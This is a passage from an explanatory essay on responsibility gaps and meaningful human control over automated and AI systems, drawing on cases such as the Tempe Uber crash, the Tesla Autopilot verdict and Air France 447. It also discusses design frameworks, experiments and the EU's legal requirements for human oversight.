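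This argument works only if the machine is independent enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not independent enough to bear any itself. Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who makes real choices but doesn't fully understand them. The comparison may work against him, because a commander who sends armed children into a village is more blameworthy if he can't control them. Sparrow would answer that we still risk punishing an officer for decisions that weren't hers. Whether that is unfair depends on what she knew. If she knew that the weapon sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, and used it where surrender was likely, she has little reason to call the punishment unfair. If the army had assured her that the weapon would never do this, we should ask whether the person who gave the assurance is responsible.

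Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for a robot's actions in advance, which they call a "blank check". This would give a general a strong motive to find out what the weapon does before accepting. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make anyone guilty, and an army could use a volunteer to protect everyone else from blame.

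Sparrow didn't expect human approval of each attack to solve the problem for long. Battles are getting faster, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. He also saw that the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire by looking at icons that a computer has already sorted into friend and foe. If the computer has labelled a friendly aircraft as an enemy, the decisive mistake happened before the pilot chose whether to fire.

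### Four kinds of gap

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is too narrow, and they distinguish four things that can go missing:

- **Culpability** is blameworthiness for a wrong, based on intention, knowledge or control. An automated car causes an avoidable crash, but each of the many people who built, regulated and drove it has a legitimate excuse.
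- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people in some circumstances. A doctor can't tell her patient why she reached a diagnosis, because she relied on a program whose workings she can't follow.
- **Public accountability** is the duty of officials to explain and justify their decisions to a public forum. A welfare office refuses a claim, and the contractor that wrote its software can't or won't disclose why.
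- **Active responsibility** is the duty to promote certain goals and prevent harm in the first place. An engineering manager sincerely believes that her product's effects on people's privacy are not her concern, or soldiers know the law but lack the training to resist pressure to misuse a new weapon.

Matthias described only the first of these. The others can exist even when we know whom to blame, and they need different remedies. Insurance can pay the victim of a crash without anyone explaining why it happened. A program that displays its reasons may help the doctor talk to her patient, but it won't make the manager care about privacy.

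Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps existed before learning machines. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little, which political theorists call "the problem of many hands". AI involves more people, including those who supply the data, and makes the result harder for any of them to foresee. Even a program that finished learning before the hospital bought it can therefore contribute to a gap.

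### Is there really a gap, and would it matter?

*Responsibility gaps*, a philosophical overview, describes these gaps as cases where intuition demands more responsibility than the leading theories allow us to assign to anyone. Someone who denies that this is a problem can argue either that there is more responsibility to assign than Matthias found, or that we should want less of it.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, takes the first route and argues that technology creates no gap, because our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines. Kiener (2025) goes further and claims that harm caused by AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for it at once. This fits the case of the missed bleed fairly well, because the maker, the hospital and the radiologist could each have done something differently,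 and one's responsibility doesn't cancel another's. But shared responsibility does little to help the patient if each of them can blame the others.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI will leave some gaps in culpability but don't consider this new or especially worrying. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept this. They would require designers to keep the total risk low, minimise the risk to each person, and make failures as rare as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but reply that this argument assumes we already know what counts as reasonable care. Engineers know this for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about it for programs whose makers can't foresee their behaviour.

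Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that some responsibility gaps are worth having. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, for example when two patients need the last ventilator. People may deceive themselves about what they are doing, pass the choice to somebody else, or make it themselves and suffer for it. Danaher argues that passing the choice to a machine is less painful than passing it to another person, because no doctor then has to live with having made the decision.

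That is a humane argument, but somebody still has to decide whether the machine will favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first, and the families can reasonably ask who decided and why. A hospital could therefore welcome a gap in culpability at the bedside and still owe the public an explanation of the rule the machine follows.

### The moral crumple zone

All these arguments concern cases in which nobody takes the blame, but in practice the nearest person often gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

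One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand at night, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, which were serious. But years of flying with automation had also given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

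Chiodo and colleagues found much the same pattern in the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, where the technology was only an alarm. The system displayed a short message that didn't say exactly where the fire was. The employee who read it was on his third day and working alone. Before anyone called the fire brigade, he was supposed to send a guard up to look, a climb of about six minutes. The guard went up into the attic of the neighbouring sacristy by mistake. The employee phoned his manager, who didn't answer at first. More than half an hour passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. Blaming only the guard who took the wrong stairs, or the new employee who phoned the wrong person, would overlook the people who designed the message, the staffing and the procedure.

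### The Tempe crash

The case that people cite most often is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, one night in March 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues summarise the last seconds from the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB):

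| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez is looking down, away from the road |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It classifies her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | It predicts a collision for the first time |
| 0.2 | It begins to slow the car and warns Vasquez |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Uber hadn't programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The warning gave Vasquez only about as much time as a person needs to react, so it was useless for handing over control.

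But she was supposed to watch the road, not rely on the warning alone. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. In Baum and Laux's terms, she had a working switch and didn't use it, so she is a poor example of someone with no control.

She also had a job that people do badly. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of her. She was supposed to hold her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake without touching either, because touching them would switch the system off. The NTSB criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency, and attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few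 months before the crash.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues regard her as a scapegoat and write that Uber escaped all legal liability. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, but their claim is a little too strong, because Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

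This result is lopsided if judged by who could have prevented the crash. Vasquez had a few seconds to brake, while Uber had months to change the software, keep a second person in the car or check whether its drivers were watching the road. Neither failure excuses the other, but a criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, and it cannot issue a partial conviction to reflect that others were also at fault.

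### The verdict against Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a carmaker, as one in Miami did in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

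Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. A 2016 promotional video showed a Tesla driving itself and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The footage later turned out to be staged. The video's description of the driver is close to a definition of a moral crumple zone.

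The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's 33% share was roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company owes about $243 million. That is far more than a third of the total, even though the jury thought McGee bore most of the fault, because only the compensation was divided according to each party's share of responsibility for the harm. The punitive damages were based on how badly the jury thought Tesla had behaved.

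Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and argues that the punitive award has no legal basis. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit only on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to just under $130 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

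The verdict is still an exception. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a Model S that had hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. Another Chinese site, IT之家, reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026) that the company has usually settled such cases shortly before a jury could hear them. The terms of this settlement are confidential. Such a settlement can compensate a family, but the public learns little about why the car didn't stop.

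### Whom do people blame, and who feels responsible?

It is hard to know how typical the Miami jury was. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about invented cases in which two drivers, one of them sometimes a machine, share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. But if a person and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore respond too weakly to faulty cars. The person and the machine both made mistakes in Tempe and Key Largo, where the person wasn't looking and the car failed to stop.

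*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsible supervisors themselves feel, rather than how much outsiders blame them. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI system blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one to choose from. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

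People with a single option felt clearly less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause it. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Ratings of the developer were about the same in all groups. The findings on the AI are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its detailed results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

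Restricting people to one option also made their decisions more accurate in the first nine situations, which is unsurprising because that option was always the correct one. Giving them two or four options did not significantly improve accuracy compared with six. In this experiment, then, the support improved accuracy only when it removed the choice that made people feel responsible.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against pseudo-choices, such as one sensible option beside one absurd one. In the last situation of their experiment, nobody could have prevented the crash. People who had picked from two or more options couldn't know that their choice made no difference, and they felt more responsible for the crash than people who had only one option. This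 suggests that a company could get its supervisors to accept blame by giving them a second option that does nothing useful.

### How much did the person steer?

Chiodo and colleagues try to describe mathematically how much influence a person has. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. In their version the oracle is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the power to stop the program doesn't count.

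Under "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the program and answers no real questions. The paper's example is Vasquez's role, although she could also have steered. In "endpoint action", the person answers exactly one real question at the end, and the answer becomes the output, as when a doctor picks one of three diagnoses. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction. In "involved interaction", the person can answer any number of real questions while the program runs, and each answer affects what the program does next. This is a Turing reduction, which can solve more problems than a many-one reduction with the same person's help.

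The more influence a person has over a decision made with a machine, the harder it is to assign responsibility afterwards. If a doctor picks the wrong diagnosis from a list of three, we know what she contributed. If she and a program exchanged 20 yes-or-no questions, the conversation could have taken more than a million paths, and it may be impossible to say which answer caused the mistake. A log of the conversation is of limited help, because even if we reran the program with a different fifth answer, we couldn't learn how the doctor would have answered the questions that followed.

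Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. It is probably less severe in practice, because investigators rarely need to trace every path. They may only need to know, for example, that the doctor typed in the wrong blood pressure at the third question. But the trade-off does explain why an organisation that mainly wants someone to blame will prefer to have one person sign off at the end, even if a person could prevent more harm by taking part earlier.

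When nobody can separate the person's contribution from the machine's, Chiodo and colleagues look to English law on asbestos. One employer's fibres alone may cause a fatal cancer, but a worker exposed at several firms can't prove whose fibres did. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled that each firm that had materially increased the risk was liable in proportion to the exposure, so a firm that accounted for 30% of a worker's exposure would pay 30% of the damages. Within months, Parliament changed the rule to let victims claim the full amount from any one of the firms, which could then divide it among themselves. The amended rule seems the better model for AI, since a patient shouldn't have to work out how much of a mistake was due to the software. However, it would be harsh if the radiologist had to pay in full.

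### Should responsibility follow control?

Chiodo and colleagues' objection to scapegoats and Matthias's argument both rely on the principle that responsibility should go with the ability to control. The principle protects people like the new employee at Notre-Dame, who had almost no power over the system that failed. It also implies that people with a lot of control should answer for how they use it, even if they were nowhere near the accident.

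The best argument against the principle is that it rewards people for giving up control. If a company is responsible only for what it can foresee and prevent, it has a reason to build systems that nobody can predict, avoid tests that might reveal faults, and leave supervision to its customers. The people its products injure then bear the losses. Partly for this reason, the law often makes someone pay without proof of personal fault. Employers pay for their employees' negligence at work, and in many countries manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. Employers and manufacturers profit from the activity, can spread the cost through prices or insurance, and are usually in the best position to make the activity safer.

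Defenders of the principle can answer that people are responsible for giving up control, as the drunk driver is under the tracing condition. This answer covers the company that avoids testing, but not one that tested its product thoroughly, warned everybody and still hurt someone in a way nobody had foreseen. If responsibility requires control, nobody is responsible in that case, even though the victim still has medical bills to pay.

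It seems best to keep the principle for blame and punishment and drop it for compensation and explanation. In the case of the missed bleed, the hospital or the manufacturer would pay the patient, even if neither could have prevented the mistake. The radiologist would owe him an honest account of what she did and what the program showed her. Whether she also deserves blame would depend on whether she had the time, the information and the authority to find the bleed herself.

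## How can control be built into a system and tested?

Decisions other people made before a radiologist's shift mostly determine whether she has the time, information and authority to catch a program's mistake. Engineers chose what the program displays, and managers set the number of scans she reads. In the 2020s, researchers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have tried to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into practical guidance for the people who make such decisions. They have also begun to test whether the resulting systems give anyone control.

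### Four design properties

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list four properties that a system needs:

- It has an explicit domain in which it may morally operate, and it stays within that domain.
- The person and the machine have compatible understandings of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
- The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
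- The machine's actions are linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One of their examples is a hiring program. Applicants answer set questions on video, and the program scores them on traits such as creativity, using their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned to do this from interviews with the employer's current staff and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and everyone above it advances to the next round. Applicants don't see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation. The employer wants to save money and hopes the program will discriminate less than people do.

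Engineers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this idea from what a system can do to what it ought to do. For example, an employer using a program that assesses job applicants' tone of voice would have to write down the reasons at stake, including the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. The employer might then allow the program to screen applicants for sales jobs but not for warehouse jobs, where tone of voice hardly matters. Software can enforce some limits, such as keeping a drone out of a forbidden area, but no sensor detects unfairness, so people have to keep checking for it and be willing to stop using the program.

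Compatible understanding depends mainly on what "competence" means. An employer looking for teamwork may want people who can settle disagreements, while an applicant may think teamwork means being agreeable. The program has only learned which faces, words and voices resemble those of employees with good evaluations. If past managers favoured people who smile a lot, the program will give smiling applicants higher scores for "teamwork". Explaining scores in terms of what applicants did and what the job requires could expose the mismatch.

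For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and others:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they can't control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. A hiring manager who can change the pass mark and hire whomever she likes has authority. But if she sees only the names of those who passed, she can't tell whether the program rejected good applicants. She would need to see some of the rejected applicants' interviews and have time to watch them. If the company won't arrange that, then under this rule it shouldn't hold her responsible for those rejections.

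The last property requires links in both directions. Whoever sets the pass mark must realise at the time that they are deciding what happens to hundreds of people and may have to answer for it. If a rejected applicant complains, somebody must be able to find the decisions that led to the rejection, such as the choice of pass mark and training interviews. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this is more demanding than the original tracing condition, which requires only that a person with the right understanding exists. Here an investigator must also be able to find that person, which requires good records.

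The hiring program as described has none of the four properties to any great extent, so the list helps to identify what is missing, though it is less useful for deciding when a system is good enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each property necessary but don't think that all four together guarantee meaningful control. Each property also comes in degrees, and they don't specify how much of each a particular system needs.

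### Five patterns for military teams

A designer also has to decide when people will exercise their control. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns:

| Pattern | What the person does | When | What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | Steers or supervises the machine alone | During the task | An accurate picture of the situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
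| Distributed real-time control | Shares control with other people | During the task | Part of the picture, provided the team has all of it | A Reaper drone, with a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst |
| Prior control | Gives precise instructions that the machine carries out alone | Hours or days before | The ability to foresee what the machine will encounter | The Harpy, which searches for a specified type of radar and attacks it |
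| Goal-based control | Sets a goal and lets the machine choose how to reach it | Before the task | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | A navigation system that picks the route |
| Human-machine teaming | Works with the machine and steps in when needed | Before and during the task | Justified trust in the machine as a teammate | Two soldiers searching a house with two robot dogs |

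Prior control depends on how well a person can predict events. Suppose an operator sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession that the operator didn't anticipate, van Diggelen and colleagues would say that the operator may have lost meaningful control. They point out that the Harpy's designers limited its search to two hours, so its user doesn't have to predict far ahead. The later Harpy NG can search for nine hours, which by the same reasoning makes control harder.

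This account makes control partly a matter of luck. Two operators could prepare equally well and send identical drones over similar villages, and only the one whose drone met a procession would have lost control. The tracking condition avoids this problem because it depends on how a system would behave in a range of situations that could have arisen. On that view, both operators had equally limited control, and the procession revealed the limits in one case.

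Goal-based control requires more of the person, because a goal leaves the machine more freedom than an instruction does. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the example of the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny drones kill people whose photographs someone has uploaded. An operator would have to know what the drones would do if the target stood in a crowd, looked like somebody else or had a partly covered face. The researchers doubt that any operator could know all this, and conclude that such a weapon would not be under meaningful control.

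They considered human-machine teaming infeasible at the time because machines showed only elementary teamwork. That judgment will soon be outdated, but better teamwork wouldn't be enough, since the soldiers would still need good reason to trust the robots.

Van Diggelen and colleagues match the patterns to circumstances rather than ranking them from worst to best. Fast operations, poor communications, the need for radio silence and large numbers of machines are reasons to choose a pattern further down the table. Unpredictable and dangerous surroundings are reasons to choose one nearer the top, where it is also easier to test the system and work out who is responsible. A city at war may have both jammed radio links and unpredictable streets. Until teaming works, none of the patterns suits such a place, which is a reason not to send the machine there.

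### Passing control back and forth

The same system may need close control at one moment and very little at another. In a system with "variable autonomy", people or the system itself can adjust its level of independence while it is running. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, argue that this can provide meaningful control without a person making every small decision. Designers have to decide which of the machine's powers can change, who can change them, when and why, and whether the change is gradual or sudden. Making these decisions forces them to define everyone's role in advance.

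The main example Methnani and colleagues use is the Apple Card, a credit card whose lending decisions came from a Goldman Sachs system. Some women received much lower credit limits than their husbands, sometimes despite better credit scores. Apple's staff could only say that an algorithm had decided, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the handling of complaints. Methnani and colleagues would have let the system decide ordinary cases and passed disputed ones to someone with the information and authority to change the result. This would have helped people who complained, but not those who never learned that someone else had received a better offer.

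*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) discusses a robot that would explore a burning building by itself but pass morally sensitive decisions, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to rescue a victim, to a human operator. The robot might recognise these decisions from the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse. The operator would also watch for sensitive decisions that the robot failed to pass on.

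Verhagen and colleagues propose scoring the operator with signal detection theory. The operator scores a hit by taking over a sensitive decision that the robot kept, and a miss by letting the robot make it. They suggest that false alarms, in which the operator takes over a decision that wasn't sensitive, are less of a problem. That seems right for one decision at a time, but an operator busy choosing the robot's route might not notice when it finds a victim.

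The handover itself can fail. Methnani and colleagues warn that a system can't assume the person will respond at all. The person must be available, capable and authorised to decide, and the delay must not cause more harm than the handover prevents. A handover can work only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the machine to respond

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If these steps take six seconds in total, it travels more than 80 metres before anything changes. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact.

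A person's belief about who is in control can also conflict with the machine's settings. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention the danger that a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, so neither acts. A clear signal helps, but the machine also needs a safe course of action if nobody responds. A car can often slow down and stop, but a robot that stops in a burning building may block the exit.

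Methnani and colleagues consider it desirable in some circumstances for the machine to take control when the person is unresponsive or under extreme stress. The machine then has to assess whether the person is fit to control it. If its assessment is wrong, she could lose control just when she has noticed something that it has failed to detect.

### A general framework

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to bring such proposals together in a framework for any autonomous system. The paper, published in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, draws on work about weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and derives nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The others tell designers to:

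- distinguish people close to the technology from those further away;
- consider the whole system, including the organisations around it;
- use meaningful control both to design systems and to evaluate them;
- keep improving the system and the people who control it;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how person and machine share or exchange control; and
- build in redundancy, so that one failure doesn't become a disaster.

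Calvert arranges the people and organisations in three layers. The technology, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. The middle layer consists of the designers, the people who train users, and the environment in which the system works. The outer layer consists of government, regulators and society. To apply the framework, a designer identifies everyone in these layers and works out how those near the technology control it and how those further away influence it. The designer then traces the chain of control and checks that the system responds to people's reasons.

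Control changes over time through two kinds of updating. In "proximal updating", the user and sometimes the machine learn from experience. In "distal updating", someone further away deliberately changes the system or its use, for example through new software, training or regulations. A hospital that checked its program thoroughly in January may therefore need to check it again after an update in June.

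Calvert is too optimistic, though, in expecting users to become better at exercising control as they learn what a system can do. Some will, but experience can also make people complacent or, as with Bainbridge's plant operators, erode the skills they need to take over.

In Calvert's healthcare example, a hospital would first establish whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a program's diagnoses. Doctors would approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the program would alert them when its confidence was low. Doctors, regulators and patients' groups would help refine the arrangement. The plan is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the doctors would catch mistakes. Calvert leaves the technical side of tracking to specialists in each field and notes that research on measuring meaningful control is still under way.

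### An experiment with shared steering

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of control. They compared two ways of dividing the steering between a driver and a car. In "haptic shared control", both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel the car's steering and push against it. In "traded control", the car steers until the driver applies more than a slight force. The car then stops steering completely, and gradually takes over again once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

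Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, recruited from students and researchers at Delft, drove in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each trip was on a rural two-way road and lasted just under two minutes. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers controlled only the steering. They had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. After one trip without automation, each person made four trips with each kind of steering, in random order. On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver hadn't intervened. The researchers had told participants that the automation could make dangerous mistakes that they would need to correct.

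After each automated trip, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These covered whether they had enough control, understood the car, felt responsible, felt safe and trusted the car, and whether the car understood their intentions and worked together with them. The simulator recorded how they steered. At the end, they described good and bad moments in their own words.

Shared steering came out ahead on four of the eight measures for which George and colleagues had made a prediction:

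| Measure | Shared compared with traded steering | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react to the car's mistake | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 |
| Greatest force the driver used | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |

The other four measures showed no clear difference: the amount of conflict between driver and car, the number of steering reversals, the smoothness of the drive, and the distance from the car's planned path. The two largest differences call for some caution because the researchers had to define reactions and interventions differently for each kind of steering. An intervention began when the driver's force started to oppose the car's in shared steering, and when the car released the steering in traded steering.

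Drivers also seemed to prefer shared steering. They rated it higher than traded steering for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues had made no predictions about these ratings and treat them as exploratory. Some drivers described the forces in traded steering as invasive and said that readapting after an abrupt takeover took effort. Ratings for responsibility were fairly high in both modes and didn't differ significantly.

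Feelings and behaviour seem to agree in the results so far, but the data confirmed only one of the 15 specific links that George and colleagues had predicted between what drivers did and how they felt. The confirmed link was that the more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

A second link was statistically significant but ran opposite to what was expected. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the car's mistake tended to feel more in control. One possible explanation is that feeling in control made people complacent, so they paid less attention. George and colleagues doubt this because shared steering produced both faster reactions and a greater feeling of control. But their analysis had already adjusted for the type of steering, so complacency could still operate within each type. They also suggest that a late reaction requires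 a bigger correction, which makes the driver feel more powerful. The link could also be due to chance. If none of the 15 links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance of at least one significant result. The link between conflict and feeling understood (p = 0.001) remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the link between reaction time and feeling in control (p = 0.014) does not.

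Drivers felt that the car understood them when it resisted less, even though it followed a path recorded in advance and didn't adapt to anyone. A manufacturer could therefore improve its ratings by softening the steering, without making the car more responsive to a driver's reasons.

The responsibility ratings are worrying for a similar reason. Telling people they were responsible seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, whichever system they used. A company could tell its drivers that they are responsible while giving them a car whose mistakes they have no time to correct.

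George and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The sample was small, nobody was in real danger, and both steering systems lacked features that a good modern one would have, such as audible warnings. They also stress that feeling in control doesn't prove that someone is, and the experiment supports that point well, whatever caused the slow reactions.

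### What a valid test would have to measure

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a scoring guide for validity that also applies to tests of meaningful control. Researchers should precisely define what they are measuring, check that the results agree with other measures of it, distinguish it from similar things and rule out other explanations. For meaningful control, the similar things include trust, comfort and accuracy.

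A placebo would help separate control from the feeling of control. Researchers could secretly disconnect the steering wheel for some drivers during part of the trip. If those drivers rated their control just as highly, the questionnaire would be measuring something other than control. The delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues came close to this test, since people who chose between useless options still felt responsible for the crash.

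Researchers could test tracking by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the system's behaviour changes when it should. Suppose they make 100 pairs of interviews for the hiring program that differ only in whether one answer shows a skill the employer wants, and the program's decision changes in 80 pairs. In another 100 pairs, only the lighting differs, and the decision changes in 30. The second figure is as important as the first, because a program that reacted to every difference would score 100 on both. This test doesn't require a questionnaire, but somebody has to decide beforehand which differences should matter.

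A test of the person's power to intervene should cover the whole handover, from the first sign of trouble to the machine's response. It should also establish whether interventions help, which requires the same comparison as a test of synergy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that this comparison is informative about oversight only if the person's main job is to oversee the AI, and not if the two work side by side without interacting. Such studies are expensive because they need skilled participants. They also don't measure how much control a person has, since someone can have full control and use it badly, as the radiologists in the knee study did.

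Tracing is better tested with a drill. An auditor could pick a decision the system made last month, ask the organisation to find the people whose choices led to it, and time the search. The auditor could then ask those people what the system tends to get wrong and what they expect to answer for. George and colleagues measured only whether drivers felt responsible, and accepted that their method couldn't show whether anyone could trace an outcome back to a person.

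For firefighting robots, Verhagen and colleagues propose combining objective measures of performance and awareness, ratings by the operator, and interviews about the reasons behind each outcome. Their proposal came from a focus group of five experts, so it still needs to be tested. Combining measures is sensible, but averaging them would be misleading because good scores on some don't make up for a failure on another. An operator who feels fully in control and explains her decisions well may still be unable to stop the robot in time.

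Current tests also leave out most of the people involved in control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats control as something that several people exercise over a long period, partly before the machine acts. George and colleagues studied one driver at a time for about 15 minutes. They couldn't observe the engineers who designed the steering, or how the drivers would behave after a month without a mistake. Their scenario also made the person better than the machine at avoiding the motorcyclist. They recommend testing the opposite case, such as when a car detects something in the driver's blind spot, where good control may mean letting the machine act.

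Tests of moral decisions tend to be artificial in another way. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, observes that most earlier experiments used short encounters and dilemmas with only two options, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save others. A real commander can often wait, send someone to look, or choose a less destructive weapon. A test that removes these options can't show whether the system would leave the commander enough time and information to use them.

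## What human control do laws and treaties require?

The European Union made human oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems in 2024, before there was an agreed way to test it. By then, diplomats in Geneva had spent a decade discussing what control people should keep over autonomous weapons. The two efforts barely overlap, because the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. But lawmakers and diplomats both had to decide how much to require. A rule can require only that a person be present, or it can require that she be able to do certain things, or that her supervision be effective.

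### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, such as by denying them a loan. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

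Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the article as requiring a human in the loop. Guidance from the European data protection authorities tries to close the loophole Green described, in which someone simply approves everything. Under the guidance, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and she must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

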